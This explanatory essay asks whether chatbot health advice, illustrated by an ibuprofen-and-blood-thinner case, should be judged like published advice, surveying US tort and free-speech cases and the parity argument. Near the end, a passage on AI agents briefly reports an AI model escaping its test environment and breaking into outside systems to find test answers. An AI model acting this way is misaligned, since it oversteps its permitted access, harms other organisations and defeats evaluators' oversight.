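# Is personalized, interactive AI advice morally and legally different from published advice?

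## Published advice, personal advice and the cases between them

Published advice, such as a health book, leaflet or podcast, is fixed in advance and the same for everyone. Personal advice is composed for one person based on what they have said about their situation, as when a doctor answers a patient's question. AI chatbots, programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, have features of both. When someone follows a chatbot's bad advice and is harmed, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether to judge the provider (the company that makes or offers the system) like a publisher or like a person who advised that individual.

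A health book might contain the true sentence "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults." *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a public information page from Britain's NHS, has a nearly identical sentence, "Most adults can use ibuprofen." Suppose a man with a sore knee tells a chatbot that he takes a blood thinner, and three messages later asks whether he can take ibuprofen. If the chatbot replies with the book's sentence, the sentence is still true, but the blood thinner makes him an exception.

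Taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant, the class of blood thinner that includes warfarin, raises the risk of bleeding because both drugs hinder clotting. Anticoagulants lengthen the time a clot takes to form, while ibuprofen changes how platelets work, according to Harvard Health's *Bad mix*. A Danish study, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), followed 51,794 patients who had started anticoagulants after a clot in a vein. For every 100 patients followed for a year, hospitals diagnosed 3.5 bleeds during periods without ibuprofen or a related painkiller and 6.3 during periods with one. For ibuprofen specifically, the adjusted rate was 1.79 times the rate without any of these painkillers. Schmidt (2025), in *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation*,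 reports a similar ratio, 1.81, for ibuprofen and related painkillers together among 114,119 patients with an irregular heartbeat.

Both studies recorded what patients happened to take, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between those who took painkillers and those who did not. The absolute risk depends on how long a person takes the drug. The first study's figures come to one extra bleed for every 36 patients who take such painkillers for a year, or, if the risk is even over time, about one for every 1,300 ten-day courses. A few tablets would not harm most men in this position. But the bleeds in the study included bleeding inside the skull, which occurred at about three times the usual rate for these patients.

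Published advice lists such exceptions for everyone, and each reader has to find their own case. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the US drug regulator's standard wording for the packet, warns that stomach bleeding is more likely in people taking a blood thinner and tells them to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. To keep the comparison simple, we can assume that neither the book nor the chatbot adds a list, so both give exactly the same words.

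People now routinely ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, up from the 230 million reported in January in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, gives a daily figure of over 40 million. These are the company's own counts, and they cover everything from reading a lab result to planning a healthier routine, so they do not show how many people acted on an answer. A 2026 Pew survey, cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), found that about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, whether for health or other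 purposes.

### Six features that usually travel together

When the ibuprofen sentence moves from the book to the chat, several things change at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

One difference is the audience. An author writes for whoever picks up the book, and reviewers and other doctors can read it too. A chatbot's reply goes to one user, and often nobody else sees it. Another difference is whether the text exists beforehand. An editor can check a fixed text before any reader acts on it, but a reply composed on the spot does not exist until the user asks.

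Tailoring means changing the content, arguments or tone of a message to suit one recipient. It requires that facts about that person are available and that the reply reflects them. In the ibuprofen case, the decisive fact was available, but the reply did not reflect it.

A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, unlike a book, so the exchange becomes a dialogue in which each message responds to the one before it. A chatbot may also remember facts about the user, either for a single conversation or for months. The last feature is who appears to be giving the advice, which affects perceived authority. Perceived authority is how expert and trustworthy an adviser seems to the person advised, whether or not that impression is accurate. An author's name on a cover, a white coat and fluent text on a screen all contribute to it.

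| Source of advice | Addressed to | Text fixed in advance? | Uses facts about the person? | Answers back? | Remembers? | Who seems to be speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health book | Anyone | Yes | No | No | No | A named author |
| Advice column answering one reader's letter | The letter writer, before an audience | No, but fixed once printed | Yes, from the letter | No | No | A named columnist |
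| Radio call-in | The caller, before an audience | No | Yes, from the call | Yes | For the length of the call | A host or guest expert |
| Online dose calculator | Whoever fills in the form | The formula is; the result varies | Only what the form asks for | No | No | The owner of the website |
| Search result | Whoever types the query | The pages are; the selection is not | The query, sometimes location or past searches | Only to a new query | Sometimes | The sites behind the links |
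| Doctor's consultation | One patient | No | Yes, from questions, examination and records | Yes | Yes, in the notes | A licensed professional |
| Chatbot returning fixed text | Whoever types | Yes | Only to select a reply | In form only | No | A company or a scripted character |
| Chatbot with memory | One user | No | Yes, though not reliably | Yes | Yes, across conversations | A fluent voice with no person behind it |

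The book and the consultation are opposites on nearly every feature, which is why the contrast between published and personal advice seems natural. The cases in the other rows are harder to classify.

An advice column gives personal advice to the person who wrote the letter and published advice to everyone else who reads it. Suppose the letter writer says she takes no other medicines, and the columnist tells her that ibuprofen is fine. A reader on warfarin who follows the same answer is following advice meant for somebody else. A radio call-in also reaches both the person asking and a wider audience, but the host can ask the caller a question before answering.

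The dose calculator uses facts about the person, such as age and weight, but nobody writes anything for that person. A programmer chose the formula in advance and could test it across the whole range of inputs. If the form has no box for other medicines, the calculation leaves out the blood thinner. A search engine user may supply the decisive fact himself, by typing "ibuprofen with warfarin", and gets back a selection of pages that other people wrote for the general public.

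A chatbot that returns fixed text has more in common with the book, although it looks like a conversation. A chatbot with memory comes close to the doctor's consultation on every feature except the apparent speaker. The cases also differ in who brings up the relevant facts, which the six features do not capture. Patients expect a doctor to ask what else they take. The man with the sore knee volunteered this information, but if he hadn't, much would have depended on whether the chatbot asked. OpenAI reports that its recent models have become better at asking for missing context.

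The chatbot's reply about ibuprofen fits neither definition well. The system wrote the reply for one man, so it was not fixed in advance as published advice is, but the system did not take into account what he had said, as it would have in giving personal advice.

### How a chatbot composes an answer

The older kind of chatbot gives only replies that its developers wrote in advance. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, matched keywords in the user's message to scripted replies, and many phone trees and customer-service pages still work by similar rules, according to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). A pharmacy that runs such a program can therefore have a pharmacist approve every reply.

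ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They then adjust them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a trial-and-error process that rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. To produce a reply, the model calculates which words are likely to follow the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No employee of the provider writes the reply or reads it before the user does.

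The "text so far" includes the conversation. According to *Context windows*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model receives at each turn all the earlier messages, the new one and any standing instructions from the developer. Its reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic calls this input, or context window, the model's "working memory", as distinct from the text used in training. In Anthropic's newer models the window holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several long novels.

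So the remark about the blood thinner is part of the model's input when it answers the question about ibuprofen, though it may not affect the answer. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills, and chat services can drop the oldest messages to make room. Neither is likely to explain a lapse after only three messages. A chatbot may also search the web and add the results to its input, as Google's Gemini does, in which case its reply draws partly on published pages.

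Memory across conversations works by adding more material. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as email, but it does not keep every detail or search the user's history for every reply. Since July 2026, American users have also been able to connect their medical records, including medication lists. ChatGPT asks permission by default before using these records, and OpenAI cautions that a drug may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

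The ibuprofen case therefore has several versions, though the man reads the same sentence in each. He may have mentioned his blood thinner three messages ago, or in a different conversation last spring. He may never have mentioned it, but a connected record lists warfarin. Or the system may have no information about it, which puts the chatbot in much the same position as the book.

### Negligence, duty of care, strict product liability and First Amendment scrutiny

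Much of the legal argument is American. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker with nearly 100 US liability cases against AI developers. Most of the claims it discusses fall under tort law, which lets injured people seek damages for civil wrongs.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. If the man with the sore knee bled and sued, he would need to show that the provider owed him some precaution, perhaps testing whether the model takes account of medicines a user has mentioned, and neglected it. He would also need to show that he took the tablets because of the reply and that they caused the bleed.

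A negligence claim fails if the provider owed no duty of care, however careless it was. The University of Florida's *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of an essay by the law professor Jane Bambauer, explains that whether a duty exists depends largely on the relationship between the parties. Strangers seldom owe each other accuracy in what they say, but physicians and financial advisers owe a duty of care to their patients and clients.

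Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the manufacturer was at fault. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the injured person generally has to prove that a commercially sold product had a defect in its manufacture or design, or should have carried different warnings or instructions, and that the defect caused the injury. The man could argue that a chatbot is defectively designed if its answers don't take into account a medicine he has just mentioned. He would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Many courts have limited that term to tangible things such as cars and drugs, though some have recently extended it to software.

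The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against the government. It also limits when courts may award damages for speech in private lawsuits, such as a user's suit against a company, because a court that orders someone to pay for what they said is exercising state power. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in an advertisement.

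When judges apply First Amendment scrutiny to such limits on speech, they usually weigh how strong the government's interest is and how closely the rule fits that interest (Killion, 2024, *Freedom of Speech*). Laws that single out speech for its subject or viewpoint typically face strict scrutiny, which is hard for the government to satisfy. Laws that apply regardless of content usually face intermediate scrutiny, as do most rules on advertising and other commercial speech. In the ibuprofen case, the provider could argue that damages would punish a true sentence that any publisher may print. The man could answer that he is complaining about a system that had his medication in its input and did not take it into account. Tone, who writes for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, thinks that such differences should not change the result for general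 information.

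## The parity argument and the premises it needs

The parity argument is the claim that courts and legislatures should judge AI answers by the rules that apply to books, blogs and podcasts with the same content. In the United States those rules strongly favour publishers. Tone begins with two mushroom hunters who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988, ate a poisonous species that the book had described as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. Tone argues that a developer should generally win too if its chatbot makes that kind of mistake.

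Tone admits that a chatbot differs somewhat from a book, because it holds a long exchange with the user and offers guidance as well as static information. He therefore also compares chatbot output to advice from a stranger, since courts have declined to find a duty of care in that case too. He concludes that the law should protect any AI output that it would protect if it came from a book or a stranger. He thinks this covers most chatbot uses, from writing stories to learning how to fix a leaky roof.

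The comparison with a book is meant to show that wrong information does not create liability by itself, and the comparison with a stranger that conversation does not either. But a doctor's advice can also consist of information that a book could print, delivered in conversation. A book or a stranger could say "Most adults can use ibuprofen", and so could a doctor, who might be liable for saying it to a patient on warfarin. Tone accepts that doctors owe their patients a duty of care because of the special relationship between them. So it is not enough that a book or a stranger could have used the same words. The argument also has to show that a chatbot's position is closer to theirs than to the doctor's. For that it needs five premises:

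1. An AI answer is the same kind of content as a published text, namely words and ideas.
2. It has the same effect on the reader as a published text with the same content.
3. The reader's own judgment plays the same role in deciding whether to act on it.
4. The provider knows as little about the individual reader as a publisher does.
5. Liability would cost the public as much useful speech as it would if courts imposed it on publishers.

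If all five are true, it is hard to see why an AI answer should face stricter rules than a book.

Premise 1 is a question of legal classification, which depends on precedent and on what free speech is for. Premise 2 is a claim about psychology. Premise 3 combines the principle that the law should trust adults to judge what they read with the factual claim that they can. Premise 4 depends on what information AI systems and the companies behind them can obtain, and on whose knowledge counts legally. Premise 5 combines a prediction about how companies respond to lawsuits with a view about how much the lost speech matters.

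### Whether AI answers are speech

Salib (2024) rejects premise 1, arguing that when ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The system has no constitutional rights. The user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. The developer has built a system that can produce almost any statement, including ideas that nobody at the company has thought of or endorsed.

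Defenders of the parity argument usually reply by appealing to readers' rights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer (2025) take a similar view. Volokh imagines a company's robot that scans old library books, including *Romeo and Juliet*, and puts them online. He argues that a court that punished the company for distributing the play would violate the rights of people who want to read it, even though Shakespeare is dead and the company may not know the play is there. Bambauer adds a point about chatbots in a 2025 blog post, *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, arguing that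 it is hard to think of anything more expressive than words that answer a listener's own questions.

The appeal to readers' rights works well against a law that bans chatbots from discussing a subject. It is less convincing when the man with the sore knee sues, because he is the reader. Volokh answers that courts protect a text for the sake of its other readers. A reply composed for one man has no other readers, so the argument needs premise 5, that a ruling in his favour would worsen the answers other people get.

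Even if premise 1 is true, it does not determine who is liable for an injury. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) defends First Amendment protection for many AI outputs but still thinks courts can deal with the harm they cause. Bambauer has little doubt that free speech law covers AI output, but she denies that this creates "anything like an absolute immunity", according to law professor Margot Kaminski's review of her work in the online journal Jotwell.

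### The premises about readers and providers

Barthold writes that what matters is a text's effect on the reader, not its origin. By that standard, premise 2 is testable, because experiments can measure effects. If people follow advice more readily when it comes in a conversation, or from a system that flatters them, the same words do not have the same effect.

*The case for treating adults as adults when it comes to AI*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), for which Tone writes, gives a historical reason to doubt that chatbots are unusually dangerous. It recalls Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about an alien invasion, which brought the US broadcasting regulator hundreds of complaints. Many of the letter writers feared that radio could deceive and destabilise people, but their predictions did not come true. The episode is a good reason to be wary of early alarm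 about a new medium. But every listener heard the same broadcast and nobody could ask it questions, so it is weak evidence about advice that responds to one person.

Some defenders could give up premise 2. Barthold says that the law protects speech "precisely because it is powerful", and he criticises a Michigan bill on chatbots and children for treating a model's persuasiveness as a reason to restrict it. On this view, a chatbot could be far more influential than a book and still deserve the same treatment. The argument would then depend more on premise 3, since strong influence is easier to accept if people can still judge for themselves.

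Tone supports premise 3 by contrasting readers with car buyers. A buyer cannot inspect every part of a car for a sticky accelerator, so the law makes the manufacturer pay for the defect. He argues that a reader can weigh an idea and reject it. FIRE argues on principle that being an adult includes the freedom to be wrong, and that the user decides what to ask and which answers to keep. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a related defence of free expression in his work on autonomy.

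Someone could hold this principle while admitting that many adults judge badly. But the comparison with car buyers depends on what readers can check. A man who reads about ibuprofen in a book knows that the author doesn't know he takes a blood thinner, so he knows to look for exceptions himself. If he told a chatbot about the blood thinner three messages ago, he may reasonably assume that the reply takes it into account, so he has less reason to check, however intelligent he is. FIRE itself holds that adults are neither immune to AI's influence nor helpless against it, which leaves open how much influence AI has.

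On premise 4, Tone argues that a developer with so many users cannot be expected to track what each of them might do with an answer. Volokh agrees. He accepts that chatbots customise their replies, but says they are still "fundamentally algorithmic" and that the program is designed for a large set of people. He also doubts that any system can tell a suicidal user from one who is playing a role.

Bambauer is less certain. She points out that a record company knew nothing about the people who heard a song on the radio, while today's technology companies often keep long records of what their users have said and done, and require them to log in. She allows that the policy behind the present rules might look less sound if technology became able to infer people's vulnerabilities.

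Volokh chose a hard case, since even a psychiatrist can misjudge whether someone is suicidal. Recognizing that ibuprofen interacts with a blood thinner takes much less insight. No employee knew about the man's medication, but it was in the system's input, so premise 4 is true of the employees and false of the system. A court would have to decide whether the provider knew, or should have used, the information in that input.

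### *Yania v. Bigan* and advice from a stranger

Tone's main precedent for the comparison with a stranger is a Pennsylvania case. John Bigan had dug a trench at his coal strip mine, with walls 16 to 18 feet high and 8 to 10 feet of water at the bottom. In September 1957 Joseph Yania, who ran another strip mine, came to discuss business, and Bigan asked him to help start a pump. Yania jumped from the top of the wall into the water and drowned. His widow sued, alleging that Bigan had taunted and enticed him into jumping, had not warned him of the danger and had not tried to rescue him.

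The case never reached a trial. In *Yania v. Bigan*, Justice Jones (1959) assumed that the widow's allegations were true and still held that Bigan was not liable. He wrote that taunting a child or a "mentally deficient" person might be negligent, but that taunting an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" was not. Bigan did not have to warn Yania, because both men were mine operators and the danger was equally obvious to them. Jones also held that Bigan had no legal duty to attempt a rescue, although he thought Bigan had a moral one.

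The case supports the idea that competent adults are responsible for what they do after listening to someone else. It is otherwise a poor match for a chatbot, because Bigan was not advising Yania, and Yania was a business visitor rather than a stranger. Jones explained that a landowner could be liable to such a visitor for failing to mention a known hidden danger. That rule did not apply to Bigan because the water was in plain view.

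A commercial chatbot invites questions, and people often ask because they cannot see the danger. The man with the sore knee did not know that ibuprofen was risky for him. The legal scholar Warren Seavey made a related point soon after the Yania decision, in *I am Not My Guest's Keeper* (1960). He agreed that Yania had been stupid to jump, and that there had been no deceit because the widow had not claimed that Bigan knew the depth of the water and Yania did not. But he thought the court's arguments did not address the issues in the case of an invited guest.

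Bambauer mentions cases that fit better, in which people won negligence suits after relying on someone who wrongly told them that no car was coming and that it was safe to go. Such cases show that a speaker can sometimes be liable for careless advice without being a doctor or a lawyer. They also make the comparison with a stranger less helpful to AI companies than Tone suggests.

### Bambauer's presumption and what would rebut it

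Bambauer's essay *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) makes a more cautious parity argument. According to the University of Florida summary, she proposes that courts start by presuming that AI companies owe the same duties as the providers of Google search results or mass media. An injured person can then try to show that the presumption does not fit the case.

The best way to rebut the presumption would be to show a special relationship between the chatbot and its user. If courts see the two as strangers with little reason to trust each other about health, the presumption stands. The summary's example of a possible special relationship is highly specialised systems for medicine or law, which courts might come to view as a virtual physician or financial adviser. A promise could also make a difference. In a passage Tone quotes, Bambauer says courts tend to treat general online speech as "buyer beware"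 unless the speaker gives some sort of warranty.

In 2023 the specialised medical system was mostly a prospect, but ChatGPT can now consult medical records that a user has connected. Someone who has connected a medication list to a chatbot has more reason to rely on its answers about drugs than someone who searches the web. The chatbot is still not a doctor, and courts may well decide that this access creates no special relationship.

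Bambauer also considers comparing AI systems to "wandering precocious children", an analogy she calls useful but strained. Parents can be liable for negligent supervision if they fail to anticipate the dangerous things a child might do. In a review, Kaminski notes that the analogy might lead courts to ask what a developer does to find and reduce recurring harms. In the ibuprofen case, a court would then ask whether the company had tested its model for ignoring medicines that users mention. The company could run that test without knowing anything about this man, so a negligent supervision claim could succeed even if premise 4 were true.

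Bambauer does not expect existing law to give the right answer automatically. In the essay's introduction, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post, she warns that the present rules on duty could turn out too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which analogies courts choose. When she and Volokh discuss the mushroom case in *AI And Free Speech*, an earlier episode of their podcast, she says it is time to think through whether the case's reasoning still makes sense. She can imagine courts giving AI companies something close to immunity, or holding them liable when they could have foreseen that careless advice would lead to injury.

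### Liability and the blocking of whole subjects

Tone's case for premise 5 starts from the point that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, but a chatbot developer cannot review every reply before a user reads it. A developer that had to pay for harmful replies would therefore need broad restrictions, which could include blocking whole subjects. It would restrict practical advice first, because people act on it. Tone's examples include identifying a cavity and choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom. Users who would have received correct answers would lose them too.

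Barthold finds a precedent in *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance used to convict a Los Angeles bookseller of possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who was responsible for the content of every book would stock fewer of them, so the public would have less to read. Bambauer worries that the problem could be worse with AI, because a few companies produce most of the output and lawmakers may be unable to resist demanding unrealistic accuracy from them. Volokh imagines a chatbot that classifies a user as fragile and withholds upsetting news, even though the user asks it to talk normally. FIRE warns that companies would have to treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch.

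These are reasonable worries, especially about strict liability. If a company must pay however careful it has been, saying less is one of the few ways to reduce what it owes. Barthold describes *Smith* as a case about strict liability. Under negligence law, reasonable precautions are enough to avoid liability. In the ibuprofen case, one such precaution might be to have the chatbot ask what else the man takes, which would delay other users by a few seconds. Tone would reply that lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win, and that courts should consider the effect on speech before they recognise a duty at all.

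Volokh has proposed one compromise between immunity and broad liability for false statements that damage someone's reputation. Under "notice-and-blocking", a company could be liable if it learns of a specific false statement and does nothing to stop the model repeating it. Bambauer fears that people would use such a system to remove true information about themselves, and that the filters would spoil good answers to other questions. Researchers could study how often this would happen.

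Tone also goes further than premise 5, which says only that liability would damage AI speech as much as it would damage publishing. He thinks it would damage AI speech more, because developers cannot check each sentence. That may be right, but it means that a difference in how chatbots produce text can matter to liability. A critic can then ask why that difference should count in the developer's favour while memory and tailoring do not count against the developer.

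### What the defenders concede

Tone does not claim that every chatbot reply deserves protection. He distinguishes a stranger who explains in general terms how someone might commit a crime from one who hears about a plan to rob a particular bank, coaches the robber through it and suggests where to hide the money. He calls the second stranger's help "informed collaboration". Courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime. Some plaintiffs now suing AI companies say that chatbots coached users in a similar way.

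Tone doubts that many of these suits should succeed. The developer of a general model has less reason to foresee an attack on a particular building than someone who writes a guide to attacking it, even if both produce the same instructions. Repeated warnings to the developer could make the harm more foreseeable, but he does not think they would overcome the First Amendment objections to creating a duty.

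AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, are a clearer exception. Tone describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during an internal exercise and broke into other organisations' systems to look for the test answers. He accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with such damage. The same model may write answers and take actions, so courts would need to work out which a lawsuit is about.

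Barthold would allow a carefully drafted law to stop chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional licence. The law could also ban deception that encourages people to rely on chatbots, such as telling a user to skip the doctor and take ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Volokh thinks the rules might be different for children when a company can be confident of a user's age. He also acknowledges that a one-to-one exchange may differ from a book, a film or a song.

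Several of these exceptions depend on the features described in premises 3 and 4. Coaching a bank robber is worse than explaining bank robbery partly because the coach knows what the listener is planning. Telling someone to skip the doctor is worse than praising a drug because it discourages him from checking. The defenders therefore accept that an adviser's knowledge and a listener's opportunity to judge can affect liability, but they disagree with their critics about how often these factors matter in ordinary chatbot answers.

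The ibuprofen reply did not help with a crime or claim to come from a doctor, so none of the exceptions covers it. But as in Tone's bank robber example, the listener had already supplied the fact that made the answer dangerous.

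## How the law treats published advice that injures a reader

The mushroom hunters in Tone's example lost their appeal in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided under California tort law. Defenders of the parity argument rely on this result, but the judges gave several reasons for it, and only some apply easily to a chatbot.

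Two British authors wrote *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and a British company first published it. Putnam bought finished copies and distributed them in the United States without writing or editing any of the text. The hunters alleged that the book misled them about how to identify the deadliest species. They sued on several grounds, including strict product liability, negligence and misrepresentation. The judge ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the appeals court agreed that the claims failed as a matter of law.

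### Why the ideas in a book are not a product

Judge Joseph Sneed, who wrote the opinion, distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. The hunters could have brought an ordinary product claim if toxic ink had poisoned them, but their injuries came from the information. Sneed consulted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, and found that its examples of products were all physical things, such as tires, cars and insecticides.

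He then asked whether the purposes of strict liability justified extending it to ideas. Justice Roger Traynor gave the classic account of those purposes in a 1944 case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor argued that a manufacturer can guard against some defects that the public cannot. It can also insure against the rest and spread the cost across its customers, while a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. Much of this applies to Putnam, which could have insured itself and charged slightly more for each book.

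Sneed admitted that spreading the cost of injuries has some appeal, but he opposed doing so for injuries caused by words. People who had to pay for every harmful error, however careful they had been, might stop sharing what they know. He quoted a New York judge who had wondered whether anyone would then dare to write about cutting trees or keeping bees. Sneed limited this concern to liability "in the absence of fault or a special undertaking or responsibility". A doctor who takes on a patient has accepted a special responsibility, so this part of the opinion does not protect doctors.

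The hunters proposed a narrower rule, covering only books that teach a physical activity and are meant for use in an inherently dangerous one. Sneed replied that ideas are often closely tied to action, and that he saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live a good life.

### Why the publisher had no duty to check or warn

In their negligence claim, the hunters argued that Putnam had a duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The court held that publishers have no such duty. It found nothing in a publisher's role that implies one, and it listed earlier cases in which courts had refused to create one and had ruled for the publisher. In those cases, a nursing student had injured herself with a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook, readers of a metalworking book had been hurt in an explosion while mixing a chemical it described, and a dieter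 had died from complications of the diet in *The Last Chance Diet*.

The First Amendment was a secondary consideration. Sneed wrote that if he were tempted to create a duty, its "gentle tug" would remind him of the social costs. The court interpreted tort law with free speech in mind, but it did not hold that the Constitution forbids every negligence claim over a book.

The hunters' last argument was that Putnam should at least have printed a warning. The court reasoned that to warn readers the book was incomplete, Putnam would have to investigate what was missing, which the court had just said Putnam need not do. It considered a warning that Putnam had not checked the text unnecessary, because no publisher guarantees accuracy.

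The court in *Winter* did not decide what the two authors owed their readers, because the hunters had sued only the publisher. Some summaries wrongly describe the case as holding that an author can be liable even though a publisher cannot. The court did observe that a publisher may choose to take on the burden of checking what it publishes, and that a claim of deliberate or malicious misrepresentation might be stronger.

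The gap about authors matters for AI because an AI company contributes much more to a chatbot's reply than an importer of finished copies contributes to somebody else's book. The company is not the reply's author in the usual sense, but it built and trained the system that composed it.

### Songs, games and a streamed drama

Courts have been equally reluctant to impose liability for entertainment. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son killed himself while listening to Osbourne's records. They argued that Osbourne had cultivated troubled young fans and had a special relationship with them, partly because his lyrics addressed the listener as "you" and could make a fan feel that Osbourne was talking to him.

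The court gave two independent reasons for dismissing the case. First, the First Amendment protected the songs unless they amounted to incitement, meaning speech intended and likely to bring about imminent unlawful action. The court adapted this test to suicide and found neither intent nor likelihood. Second, the defendants owed no duty of care. California courts weigh several factors to decide whether a duty exists, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how much a duty would burden the community. Because a duty here would restrict art, the court required a very high degree of foreseeability.

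The parents relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station was liable for a fatal car crash. The station had broadcast live the movements of a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles and offered a prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road. The California Court of Appeal distinguished the case because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier, with no "real time" urging and no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. The announcements in *Weirum* went out to everyone, so live encouragement to do something dangerous was enough for liability there, even without tailoring.

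In *Watters v. TSR, Inc* (1990), a mother claimed that her son became so absorbed in Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out adventures described in booklets, that he lost touch with reality and killed himself. The trial judge dismissed the suit on First Amendment grounds, in a *Memorandum Opinion* that gave the game the same general protection as literature. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result under Kentucky negligence law, without deciding the constitutional question. It held that a company may sell a game without checking every prospective player's mental condition, since the only sure way to keep the game from fragile people would be not to sell it at all.

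The same court later rejected claims against makers of video games, films and websites over a 1997 school shooting (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal*, 2002).

The family of a 15-year-old girl who died in 2017 sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide. They alleged that Netflix had failed to warn viewers properly and had used individual data about its users to steer vulnerable children towards the series. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed the claims in *The Estate of B.H. v. Netflix, Inc* (2022). She held that the complaint was really about the content of the series, because without the content there would be no claim. She followed *Winter* on strict liability and *McCollum* on duty. California law requires universities to protect their students, but she reasoned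 that the alleged targeting did not give Netflix the kind of control over viewers that a university has over its students.

FIRE's *Herndon v. Netflix, Inc* describes a brief that defended the company by comparing its recommendations to a bookseller's. The comparison is a good one because, although Netflix may have chosen which series to show each viewer, everyone who watched a series saw the same episodes. A chatbot differs from Netflix in that it also generates the text.

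The Netflix decision is weak authority on targeting. The judge had other grounds for dismissal, including that the family had brought the negligence and strict liability claims after the two-year time limit. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2024 based on the time limit and on who was entitled to sue, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds Dismissal Of Wrongful Death Class Case Against Netflix* (2024). In February 2025, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back because of a new decision about when federal courts lose jurisdiction. No appeals court had by then decided whether personal targeting changes a publisher's legal duties.

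### The subscriber who queried a news service

*Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a decision of New York City's civil court, involved a technology closer to a chatbot. Daniel subscribed to a service that let customers retrieve news by computer. He looked up a report on a Canadian oil company, invested based on it and lost money. The report had not made clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars, and he sued Dow Jones for negligence.

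The court dismissed the claim. New York law allowed people to sue over careless statements only if they had a special relationship with the speaker, but Daniel was one of thousands of subscribers. The court thought his position was much like a newspaper buyer's. It also held that a news service deserved the same free speech protection whether it reached the public on paper or through a computer.

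*Daniel* is good evidence that paying for a service and typing a query do not by themselves create a duty of care. The service answered Daniel's request with a report that any other subscriber could have retrieved, so it resembles the search engine more than the chatbot with memory. If he had told the service that he was investing in US dollars, and it had composed an answer that ignored this, it would have been harder to compare him to a newspaper buyer.

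### *Krone* and the horseradish remedy

European law reached a similar result on strict liability by different reasoning, with no First Amendment to consider. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper, *Kronen-Zeitung*, printed a column by a herbalist who recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The printed instructions were to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, but they should have been two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher for €4,400.

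Austria's supreme court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the newspaper was a defective product under the 1985 directive on product liability. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), the Court held that it was not. The directive covered movable goods but not services, and the Court classed the advice as a service that the newspaper merely carried. The wrong instruction did not concern how to use the newspaper itself, so it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics and could not make the newspaper defective.

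The Court added that the directive allows other kinds of liability under national law, including liability for fault. *Krone* therefore protects publishers less than *Winter* does, because it rules out only strict liability under the directive and leaves open whether a newspaper must take care to avoid printing the wrong unit of time. The EU has since replaced the directive with one that covers software.

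### Charts, seals and a manual for criminals

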